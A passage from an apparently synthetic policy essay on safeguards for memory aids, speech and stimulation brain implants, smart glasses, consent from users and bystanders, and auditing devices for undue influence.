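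The case against comforting edits is that users may forget them. The widower understands the summaries today, but in five years he may not remember that he changed them. The MIT team suspects that people forget their own edits but has not tested this. Its experiments used only edits made by someone else, so nobody knows whether choosing an edit makes people less likely to forget it. Edits can also affect other people or a later decision. A woman who asks for gentler accounts of her partner's outbursts may lose the record that would have persuaded her to leave.

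The right rule depends on whether the edit hides, softens or invents something. The widower asks only to hide photographs that he can still look at whenever he likes, so the aid should comply. A softened summary of a quarrel is acceptable if the user knowingly turned on softening and can open the full transcript. The aid should also remind her from time to time that softening is on.

Invented material needs a stricter rule. It should carry a permanent mark, and the memory aid should never use it to answer questions about what happened. The widower might ask for a picture of his grandson's birthday party with his late wife added to it, or talk to a chatbot that imitates her. *Remember You* (2026), a study of such "deadbots", describes the result as a mixture of human recollection and software-generated material. A picture like this can be a comfort, and there is no good reason to forbid it,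 but without these controls the memory aid might later treat it as a record of the party.

Relatives sometimes want a memory aid to give false answers. For example, a woman with dementia asks where her husband is, years after his death, and her children want the aid to say he is at work because the truth upsets her afresh each time. Carers disagree about whether people should tell such lies, and a device is less able than someone in the room to judge whether one is appropriate at that moment. If she chose an answer while she could still decide for herself, the aid should normally give that answer. Otherwise it should offer to call one of her children, without inventing an answer or telling her about the death.

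## Neurotechnology that reads or changes brain activity

A memory aid can only record what people say or do. Some brain implants can detect words a person has only imagined, and others send signals back into the brain, but Emotiv's headset can do neither. Safeguards for neurotechnology therefore have to start from what each device can detect.

### What each sensor detects

| Device | What it detects | What it does well | Main limit |
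|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp headset (EEG) | Combined electrical activity of very large groups of brain cells | Sleep stages, seizures, drowsiness | The skull blurs the signal, and blinks or jaw movements can drown it out |
| Wristband (EMG) | Electrical activity in the forearm muscles | Gestures, handwriting | Misses anything that doesn't reach the muscles |
| MRI scanner | Changes in blood oxygen over several seconds | The gist of a story, the rough content of a picture | The person must lie still in a large machine |
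| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Combined firing of the cells beneath each electrode | Attempted speech | Surgery |
| Electrodes in the brain | Firing of cells close to each electrode tip | Attempted and imagined speech, cursor control | Surgery, and coverage of only a few small areas |

Meta's researchers reported in 2025 that people wearing its wristband could write 20.9 words per minute by moving their fingers as if they held a pen. The software was trained on data from thousands of other people and needed no training on the new user. It could detect movements too small to see, but not thoughts the wearer didn't act on.

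Surface electrodes disturb less tissue than electrodes pushed into the brain. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* adds that they should be less affected when individual cells drop out, because they measure many cells at once.

### How a decoder turns signals into words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most heavily used speech implant so far. Its user is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to talk, software measures the firing of neurons around each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make, or whether he is silent. A language model then finds the likeliest word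 sequences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. At the end of the sentence, a larger language model ranks these sequences, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read the top one aloud.

Much of the decoder's accuracy comes from its language model. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) describes a decoder without one, which got 23.8% of characters wrong on another set of implant recordings. But a language model makes mistakes harder for a listener to notice, because it turns a poor signal into fluent English. The man with ALS rated one sentence, about "a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct. A provider could also adjust the model to favour polite phrases or a sponsor's name, and the user would appear to have said them.

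Picture decoders rely on similar guesswork. After training on scans from seven people, a 2024 system called MindEye2 needed only about an hour of scans from a new person to produce recognisable versions of photographs that person was looking at. An image generator supplied much of the detail, so a sharp picture doesn't mean that the scan contained that much detail.

Software that produces a focus score typically measures the strength of several brain rhythms and compares them with recordings labelled "focused" or "distracted". If the company labelled every recording made during mental arithmetic as focused, a high score means that the wearer's signal resembles those recordings. The resemblance may even come from the wearer frowning as people did during the arithmetic.

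### Scanners and headsets

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that could recover the gist of a story from MRI recordings of brain activity. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories in a scanner so that software could learn how their brains responded to language. To decode a new brain recording, a language model proposed wordings, the software predicted the brain response to each, and the system kept the wordings whose predicted responses matched the recording best. The decoder also worked on stories that people told silently to themselves.

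The decoder recovered meaning much better than wording. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later comparison in which the decoder had a word error rate of 97% and the better of two newer systems had a rate of 95%.

The decoder also needed the participant's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people did little better than chance, and participants could defeat one trained on them by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The long training now offers less protection, because in 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to new people using about an hour of scans, which could be recorded while those people watched silent films. Refusing to lie still protects people as well as it did before.

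The results for scalp recordings (EEG) are far worse. Yang and colleagues describe a careful test in which software had to identify which of five vowels 16 people had heard. It was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Several systems that supposedly turn EEG into text scored as well or better on random noise. Some tests had given the software the correct previous words at each step, so it could predict the next one without the brain signal. Without this help, three well-known systems had word error rates above 108%, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

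A company that says its headset can read words should publish the software's score on noise alongside its score on real brain signals, using sentences and people that were not in its training data. The same check would be useful for headsets that give a focus score.

### Speech implants in 2026

Brain implants have made real progress. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. He also communicated 183,060 sentences of his own, mostly using older versions of the decoder. He rated 53.3% of these sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 using his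 previous head-controlled mouse.

Other systems produce sound directly, without waiting for a finished sentence. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a team at the University of California, Davis, produced speech in which 94% of words were intelligible, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. In an earlier live test by the same group, listeners typically got about 44% of words wrong. The 94% figure comes from a reanalysis of recordings and still needs to be confirmed in a live test.

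Vocabulary and test sentences also affect these figures. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system with surface electrodes that reached 47.5 words per minute with a delay of about a second. On average, its test sentences had appeared almost seven times in the training data. The result still has some value because people do repeat themselves, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system handles sentences the user has never tried.

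Company announcements are harder to judge. Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. That is a more natural test than reading prompts from a screen, but a successful call doesn't show how often the device gets a sentence wrong.

### Imagined speech and the unlocking phrase

All these speech implants rely on the user trying to speak, which is tiring. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether imagining the words is enough. Three people with implants imagined saying sentences shown to them, after up to an hour of training on imagined speech and more on attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder's error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two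 of the participants, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up imagined speech at better than chance. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* had described it as likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-movement areas, which would have given users some privacy through anatomy alone.

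The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish that output, partly for privacy. The software did not decode a complete, intelligible private thought from anyone in the study, but the counting result is enough to justify a safeguard.

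The researchers' main safeguard is an unlocking phrase. The system would show nothing unless its user, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang" before a sentence. The researchers gave her 40 sentences with the phrase and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%, 95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

According to the study's methods, the software decoded all of the woman's inner speech and suppressed the words unless the password phrase was among them. It had to decode the speech to find the phrase. The New York Times (2025) incorrectly reported that the computer decoded her inner speech only after it detected the password. Anyone who controlled the computer could turn off the suppression or save the suppressed text. A safer design would use a small detector that recognises only the phrase, discards everything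 else, and starts the full decoder only after detecting the phrase.

The reliability figure is also uncertain because only 40 trials tested whether the system stayed locked. Even if it stayed locked in all of them, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as 7%, which would be far too high for a device someone wears all day. The language model had also learned a 50% probability that a sentence would contain the phrase, matching the test. A model for everyday use should have a much lower probability, which would reduce false unlocking but might also make the system miss the phrase when the user intends it.

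Hearing or reading the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang" might also unlock the system. In the same study, one participant's implant identified which of seven words she was listening to 92.1% of the time, but the trials didn't include someone else saying the phrase aloud. Until researchers test this, systems should require a second action along with the phrase, such as looking at a button.

For implants that decode attempted speech, Kunz and colleagues trained the decoder to ignore imagined speech by labelling examples of it as silence. This worked well on recordings, because the brain signals also showed whether the person intended to move. They have not tested it live.

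### How a closed-loop stimulator chooses its dose

Conventional deep brain stimulation uses fixed settings that a doctor chooses, usually with more than 100 pulses a second. Closed-loop devices, such as Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, adjust their settings automatically.

In Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second often becomes stronger when the patient is stiff and slow. Suppose a doctor sets an upper and a lower threshold for the strength of this rhythm and lets the device vary its current between 2 and 3.5 milliamps. The device slowly increases the current if the rhythm rises above the upper threshold, reduces it if the rhythm falls below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rhythm is only an indirect measure of the symptoms, and it also changes with movement and sleep, so poorly chosen thresholds can result in the wrong amount of current.

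In a 2024 trial at the University of California, San Francisco, this kind of stimulation roughly halved the time that four patients spent with their most troublesome symptom, compared with conventional stimulation. The patients didn't know which type they were getting.

Another team at the university used the method to treat severe depression in one woman. Her implant detected a pattern in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that tended to accompany her worst symptoms. It responded with six seconds of stimulation elsewhere in the brain, for a total of up to about 30 minutes a day. Her score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to below 10 within months. A single case can't establish how many others would benefit, but it shows that a device can now respond to a mood before the person decides to do anything about it.

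### Implants for memory and sight

Memory implants stimulate the brain to improve recall, rather than storing or inserting memories. In a 2018 study, researchers recorded cells in the hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories, while epilepsy patients looked at pictures. They then trained software to predict activity in one part of the hippocampus from activity in another, using trials in which the patient later remembered correctly. Stimulation that imitated the predicted pattern improved memory scores by about 35%.

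A 2024 follow-up with 14 patients used fixed stimulation patterns for categories of picture, such as animals or buildings. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. An earlier study of 49 patients found that simpler stimulation of the same region made memory worse. If a later device can reliably strengthen some kinds of memory more than others, someone will have to decide which to strengthen. AI glasses raise the same selection problem, but with this device the user would have no original recording to check.

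The best recent evidence for artificial sight comes from PRIMA, a chip 2 millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina. Glasses with a camera send the picture to the chip as infrared light, and its 378 pixels stimulate the remaining cells. In a trial reported in 2025 of people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, 26 of the 32 who completed a year could read substantially smaller letters than before. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious side effects, mostly soon after surgery.

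Claims for implants in the brain's visual areas go much further than published results. In 2024 Elon Musk said that Neuralink's Blindsight implant might eventually give people better vision than natural eyes. In a study published in 2021, a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could identify some letters and the edges of objects.

A gesture that restores an unaltered view is harder to provide in a visual prosthesis, because the chip has so few pixels that the processor has to enlarge, simplify or sharpen the picture. A user who switches off all this processing may see nothing useful. She could still have a plain mode that shows the camera's picture with the same contrast everywhere, and a guarantee that nobody can pay to have one doorway drawn more clearly than another.

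### Mood, personality and the sense of agency

A Dutch case report from 2004 describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under deep brain stimulation and ran up debts. With the stimulator off, he was calm but bedridden. His doctors found no setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility. While the stimulator was off, he chose to have it switched on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors were right to ask him then, because the stimulation might have affected his judgement about whether to continue it.

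Researchers disagree about how often such changes happen. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018) that ethicists had based large claims on a small number of cases. Parkinson's disease can itself alter mood and personality, as can its drugs, which doctors usually reduce after surgery. A patient's sudden ability to walk again may also disrupt a couple's routines.

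These are good reasons to doubt any single case, but they don't show that the effect is rare. In a 2015 German study, 22% of patients and 44% of carers reported negative changes in mood or personality after surgery. The study doesn't establish whose reports were accurate, but it does show that a clinic that asks only the patient may miss changes that carers notice.

Some people welcome the changes that brain stimulation causes. When the philosopher Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder, many said they felt more like themselves. A questionnaire that scored every change as damage would give misleading results for these patients.

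Evidence on the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions, comes mostly from interviews. One patient with a stimulator for depression wondered how much of her was still her. Closed-loop devices could worsen such doubts, because they change the dose without the patient's knowledge, or ease them, because they stimulate less when stimulation isn't needed. No large trial has settled which. Devices that only read brain activity can also affect patients. A woman whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures came to feel that it was part of her, and she grieved when she lost it.

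### Controls on decoding

Decoding on the device, or on a computer in the user's home, keeps the words away from the provider. This is already possible, though the equipment is bulky: the man in Card and colleagues' study had four computers on a wheeled cart. But decoding locally doesn't determine who keeps the recording. The researchers saved all his sessions to train later decoders unless he turned on a "privacy mode". That default is reasonable in a trial he had joined for research, but a commercial product should leave saving off until the user turns it on.

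His speech decoder ran continuously, but he had to look at a button to start controlling the cursor. Requiring the button is better for private moments, but a paralysed user also needs a way to call for help without first finding it. A device could keep one emergency command available while everything else is locked.

Important messages also need confirmation. About 8% of decoded everyday sentences are wrong, so nobody should treat a decoded "yes" to an operation as final until the user has confirmed it another way, such as with eye movements.

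### Controls on stimulation

A stimulator should have limits on current, pulse length and total daily dose that its adaptive software cannot change. The 30-minute allowance in the depression case is an example. These limits prevent an algorithm from raising the dose indefinitely, but they cannot prevent every change in mood, because ordinary doses can cause mania too.

Limits also don't protect patients if an intruder can rewrite them. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven worked out the wireless protocol of a neurostimulator already in use and found that the protocol had no security. Anyone close enough with the right equipment could have read data from the device or changed the treatment. No criminal is known to have done this to a patient. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to show regulators how they will find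 and fix security flaws.

Authenticated updates prevent some tampering with implants. The maker adds a digital signature to each update, and the implant refuses any software whose signature doesn't match. This stops a stranger from installing software, but not the maker or someone who has stolen the maker's key. A doctor should therefore be able to restore the previous version, and the patient should know when an update changes how the device chooses its dose. Strict authentication can also lock out an emergency doctor who has never met the patient. One compromise is to let any hospital switch the device to a safe setting, but not reprogram it.

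Patients should be able to read a log of when the stimulation changed, by how much, what signal triggered it, and which software version was running. If a man's family notices that he has been reckless since Wednesday, they can check whether the current rose on Tuesday night. The log would be evidence of a connection but wouldn't prove it. The log could also be used against him. In 2017, prosecutors in Ohio charged a man with arson partly on the basis of data from his pacemaker. The patient should therefore hold the detailed log, and the maker should receive only what it needs to detect faults.

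The simplest safeguard for a headset is to switch it off. Some epilepsy implants also stop stimulating while the patient holds a magnet over them, which works even if the software has failed. But for someone with advanced Parkinson's disease, a sudden loss of stimulation can bring back severe symptoms and has occasionally been fatal. The safe state for that patient is a fixed dose of stimulation that a doctor has already tested, with the adaptive software turned off. The implant has to store that setting itself so that the setting still works without a network connection or a company to support it (see the section on supervision).

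## Obtaining consent from users and bystanders

Gentle summaries, blurred bars and decoded speech are all easier to justify if the user agreed to them. That agreement is hard to obtain and quickly goes out of date, because the software may later do things the user hadn't heard about when they agreed. These systems also affect bystanders, who usually have no chance to agree.

### What makes consent valid

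Consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that people understand what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, agree to a specific purpose by a clear action, and can withdraw as easily as they agreed. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which a sponsored label may not involve, and it lets companies process some of that data on grounds other than consent. Providers should therefore apply the same conditions for consent to both data processing and alterations to what people perceive.

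A single click at setup rarely meets these conditions. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with the US National Security Agency and required them to give up their first-born child.

Reading the terms carefully would not tell users what they are consenting to if the system adapts daily. If a wearer agrees to "personalised labels" and a feedback loop then adjusts them for months, even the provider could not have described the result at setup. Providers also change their terms. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US advocacy group EPIC (2026) cites reports that Meta revised the privacy policy for its glasses in April 2025 to support AI training, when many people already owned a pair.

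### A procedure for asking

A provider should first list every alteration its system can make and every record it keeps, including copies held by other companies. No experiment shows that such a list improves consent, but without one the provider can't describe its product accurately or, as REMORA's developers found, be sure of deleting every copy.

The provider should then ask separately about four things. For AI glasses, the questions might look like this:

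| Request | Example | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Keep pictures of what you look at for 30 days? | The glasses answer from the live view and keep nothing |
| Inference | Use your gaze to estimate which shops interest you? | Labels appear in order of distance |
| Alteration | Blur advertisements on buildings? | The view stays as it is |
| Sponsorship | Let businesses pay for a place among your labels? | No paid labels appear |

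People answer differently when asked about each choice separately than when offered a single "accept" button. In a 2020 experiment on cookie notices with 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that putting detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. Removing the refusal button from that page raised consent by about 22 points. The sample was small, but the result suggests that many people who press "accept" would refuse some of what it covers.

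People stop paying attention to repeated requests for consent. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. A provider should therefore leave optional features off and ask about each one when the user first tries it, instead of asking about them all during setup.

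The system should also remember when someone refuses. EU governments have backed such a rule for cookies and similar tracking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that their text would require companies to let people refuse with one click and to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, compared with the six months the European Commission had proposed.

After requesting consent for any feature that could mislead the user or expose private information, the device should give the user a short test. The questions could cover what the glasses will keep, what they will change, and how to stop them. With four possible answers to each question, someone guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right, compared with 1 in 8 for yes-or-no questions. If the user gets one wrong, the device should explain the point and ask a different question about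 it.

There is good evidence that such checks are needed. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In the study's online survey, 3% answered all three questions about permissions correctly. The evidence that tests help comes mainly from medical research. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reported in a 2004 review that testing participants and correcting their mistakes improved scores in all five trials that tried it, though some people may have memorised the answers. Longer conversations with a person seemed to work best, which a company selling brain implants can afford more easily than one selling phone filters.

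The provider should ask for consent again when the system starts to record a new kind of data, draw a new kind of inference, alter something new or accept money from a new type of sponsor. A security fix needs no new consent. Gradual change is harder to handle because no single update seems important enough to require asking again. Every few months, the provider could show the wearer a saved street scene with the labels from setup and with the current labels, and ask which version they want. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and a provider would have to check that wearers notice the differences that matter.

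Withdrawing consent should take no more steps than giving it. Companies have a financial reason to make withdrawal harder. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. A wearer should be able to say "stop changing what I see" without opening an account page, and stopping one feature should not disable the others. The provider must also tell people what withdrawal can't undo. The provider can delete a recording, but it may be unable to remove what a model has learned from that recording, and it can't remove a false memory the system has caused.

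### Workers and children

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. Its 2020 guidelines on consent allow an exception when refusal has no bad consequences. In their example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere.

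A warehouse that gives its staff glasses could meet that standard by letting them use a handheld scanner instead, with the same pay and targets. If it can't offer an alternative, it should not claim that staff have consented. It should instead justify each function, consult the workforce, and limit the glasses to what the job needs. Giving directions to a shelf may pass that test. Scoring how often a worker looks away from the shelves probably would not, and a worker's signature should not make it acceptable.

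Under the GDPR, children can consent to online data processing by themselves from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Below that age, a parent must agree. Parental consent protects a child from a company more than from the parent, who may be the one who wants the recordings. For an optional feature, a provider should therefore require both the parent and the child to agree. When the child is old enough to consent alone, the provider should ask them again and offer to delete the childhood record.

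Schools may decide not to rely on individual consent, because a pupil who agrees to wear camera glasses also records classmates who may not have agreed to be recorded. Gulf News' *‘Pervert glasses’ spark privacy backlash across Europe* reports that schools in Oslo have banned the glasses.

### Dementia and advance directives

A diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether someone can consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Retaining it for only a short time doesn't rule a person out. A woman who will forget the conversation by evening may therefore be able to agree to a memory aid that photographs her lunch, but not to having her recordings sent to a company abroad.

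A woman with dementia who wears a recorder will forget that she agreed to it, so her carers can't rely on a single agreement. The nursing researcher Jan Dewing developed a method called process consent, in which carers keep checking whether a person with dementia still seems willing, partly by watching how they behave. If the woman keeps taking the recorder off, her carers should treat that as a refusal, unless she takes it off only because the clip is uncomfortable.

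When a patient can no longer decide, someone else may have to, but relatives don't always know what the patient would want. A 2006 review of 16 studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that patients' representatives correctly predicted their treatment preferences 68% of the time. Still, requiring the patient's own consent in every case would be worse, as critics of Chile's bill have pointed out.

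In an advance directive, a person who can still make decisions states what should happen when they no longer can. A man with early dementia could write that he wants his conversations recorded but never wants his memory aid to invent comforting answers. His family would then have better evidence of his wishes than a guess.

Philosophers disagree about how far such statements should bind. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed happy. He argued that if she had earlier asked not to be treated in that condition, doctors should respect her decision because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that people can't foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that the patient's current interests should count for more. With a memory aid, Dresser's argument is stronger whenever the person shows distress, because switching off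 a recorder seldom puts their life at risk.

Advance directives also have weaknesses specific to these devices. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if circumstances arise that the person did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision. Software that changes every month would often create such circumstances. The man who agreed to recording may never have imagined an aid that talks in his late wife's voice. His directive should therefore describe purposes and limits instead of product features, and expire for any function that did not exist when he wrote it. He should also keep a copy with a doctor or lawyer, because anyone able to edit the memory aid could otherwise edit his instructions.

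### A device that affects the decision to stop

Some devices can change the judgement a person needs to withdraw consent. The Dutch patient whose brain stimulation made him manic could decide about it only while the stimulator was off. A memory aid can have a similar effect without acting directly on the brain. If its owner asks, "Have I been happy with you?", and the aid retrieves records of three pleasant afternoons but none of her complaints, she will probably keep it.

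Dependence is a separate problem, because a user may judge clearly that she wants to stop but be unable to manage without the device. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Among the 13 they retested three years later, heavier use was associated with a steeper decline. Thirteen people are too few to establish much, but the possibility is serious enough that providers should plan for it by letting users reduce help gradually and take their records with them in a form another device can read.

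For features that can affect judgement, the user should name a person outside the company who can raise concerns, and should have regular periods without the feature before deciding whether to continue. She should also be able to stop the feature without using the software under review. If her capacity is in doubt, carers should accept a clear "stop" more readily than a "continue", because ending an optional feature usually does less harm than imposing it. The exception is a stimulator that controls severe symptoms. If she says "stop", it should be switched to its safe fixed setting, and a proper assessment should follow.

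### Bystanders and the recording light

Consent is much harder to obtain from bystanders than from users. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that regulators consider it difficult to get consent from non-users. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, therefore concentrates on the companies. Someone who films a dinner and shows it only to friends falls outside the GDPR, but the exemption ends if they post the video publicly or use the glasses for work. Either way, the maker of the glasses and the provider of the AI remain responsible for their own data processing, and they may not rely on the wearer to inform other people.

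The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, wants bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs that make recording obvious. She says the warnings must be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". The statement isn't binding.

Current lights fall well short of that. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports a study by HateAid, a German campaign group, which found that 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in the result because it has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses, but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2019), had already judged lights and sounds ineffective in crowded public places.

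Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that an update to Meta's second-generation glasses shuts off the camera if someone has tampered with or destroyed the recording light. Older software reacted only if the light was covered. The update prevents some secret filming, but it doesn't help passers-by who see the light and don't know what it means. Phone alerts could give bystanders more information, though someone on a crowded train might get one every minute.

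Rules for particular places avoid some of these difficulties. The EDPB lists medical facilities, schools, changing rooms and toilets among the places where recording may be inappropriate or illegal. The G7 DPAs (2026), the privacy regulators of seven large economies, note that some exam rooms and courts already restrict the glasses. A venue that bans the glasses completely could exclude a blind visitor who relies on their spoken descriptions. A better rule would let her use the glasses for live descriptions if the venue knows they cannot store or share the pictures.

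Soares reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated EU position, citing facial recognition, gaps in protection for bystanders and new forms of gender violence. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, agreed that safeguards are needed but expressed confidence in existing EU rules. Courts may act sooner, as Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and a ruling is due by 24 December 2026.

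*Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave it until 25 November to respond. An earlier letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), asked how Meta would get express consent from every bystander whose face its glasses might scan.

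Smart glasses cannot check whether someone has agreed to face recognition without first scanning their face, and they would have to scan everyone else on the street too. Deleting the faces that don't match would reduce the harm, but the scans would still have taken place without consent. Glasses should therefore not identify strangers by their faces in public. The most sympathetic exception is letting a blind user recognise friends who have enrolled, and even then the glasses would have to delete every other face immediately.

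### Training AI on the footage

Bystanders may also end up in training data. Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* mentions reports that material annotated for AI training included bathroom visits and banking details. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes train AI without consent if it has a "legitimate interest". It has to identify that interest, show that the processing is necessary, and weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. Rijo reports that the EDPB thinks this would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training on footage of bystanders.

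On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its new Article 88bis would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the interests of AI companies would generally prevail. Cornelißen reads the text more cautiously, because companies would still have to weigh the interests of the people whose data they use. On either reading, a glasses maker would have a stronger argument for relying on legitimate interest than it has now.

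The text would allow sensitive data, such as health information, only when it enters the training material incidentally. Glasses collect a lot of such data incidentally, including pictures of people entering a cancer clinic. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if it couldn't, keep them out of the system's output, but it would have to look for them first.

The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training. Governments removed it and kept the GDPR's existing right, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. People would therefore keep their current protection but not gain the stronger one the Commission proposed. Either right does little for someone who never learns of the recording. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that you were filmed.

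None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any of the text could change in the negotiations that follow. Until then, a careful provider would leave bystanders out of training data, or remove their faces and voices before anyone uses the footage.

Deletion on request has a similar difficulty. To find one bystander in its archive, a provider would need a picture of her face and would have to search all its users' recordings for it. Asking her for the time and place of the recording is less intrusive. Deleting unsaved footage within hours protects more people, because it also covers those who don't know they were recorded.

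### When the glasses alter someone else

Even if everyone recognised the camera's indicator light, it would not show bystanders that the glasses were altering their appearance. The camera has to run whether the software is reading a street sign, slimming a stranger's body or replacing a stranger's expression, so the light looks the same in each case, and only the wearer sees the result. The software can also alter a saved video weeks later, when the person filmed can no longer see the light.

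A bystander who knew that someone's smart glasses were altering how she appeared would still have no way to refuse. She could carry a device that broadcasts a "do not alter me" signal, but the glasses would have to identify which person in view had sent it, and others could use the signal to track her. People without such a device would have no protection.

Reviewers should therefore check a feature's effects on bystanders separately, asking whether it changes how someone judges an identifiable person, whether that person could find out, and what they could lose. Captions for a deaf wearer pass this check easily. Enlarging a stranger's smile or making her look drunk should require her agreement, because subtle changes in the speed-dating experiment had an effect without being noticed. Blurring faces can be allowed by default because it protects bystanders more than it misrepresents them.

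Removing people altogether is harder to judge. Nobody has a right to a stranger's attention, and a commuter who mutes a man begging outside the station could have worn earplugs or looked away. But earplugs muffle all voices, while a product that let users remove beggars, or people of one ethnic group, would turn a private habit of ignoring them into a standard feature. Everyone on a street could then stop noticing the same people. Providers should let users quieten all voices but not choose a category of person to erase, and calls for help should always get through.

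## Auditing a system for undue influence

Even when a wearer has agreed to sponsored labels, nobody may know whether the labels change where people go. To find out, an auditor has to compare what people do with the feature on and off, which requires access that providers rarely give. There seems to be no standard procedure for auditing glasses, memory aids or brain headsets in this way. The nine steps below combine methods from psychology, clinical trials and tests of online platforms.

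| Step | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| List the channels of influence and who gains from each | Sponsorship contracts, ranking rules, the goals the software optimises |
| Fix outcomes and thresholds in advance | A public registry that the provider doesn't control |
| Record the raw and displayed streams together | A test mode that exports both, or a camera behind the lens |
| Run matched test profiles | The right to create test accounts without identifying them to the provider |
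| Run a randomised trial with users | A switch for the feature that the auditor controls |
| Test recall after a delay | The original recordings, and a way to contact participants again |
| Tell users what happened and ask if they endorse it | A record of what the device showed each person |
| Check vulnerable groups | Recruitment through clinics and charities, with consent to use health data |
| Repeat after updates | Notice of every change, and copies of earlier versions |

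### Planning the audit

The auditor first lists the ways the system could influence someone. On a pair of display glasses, these include which shops get a label, how bright each label is, how soon it appears, what the speaker recommends, and which shop comes first when the wearer asks about the street the next day. For each one, the auditor notes who gains. A café might pay the provider for every visit, for example, which the auditor could learn only from the contract. A feedback loop can also favour a shop that nobody has paid to promote, so the auditor needs to know what goal the software optimises as well.

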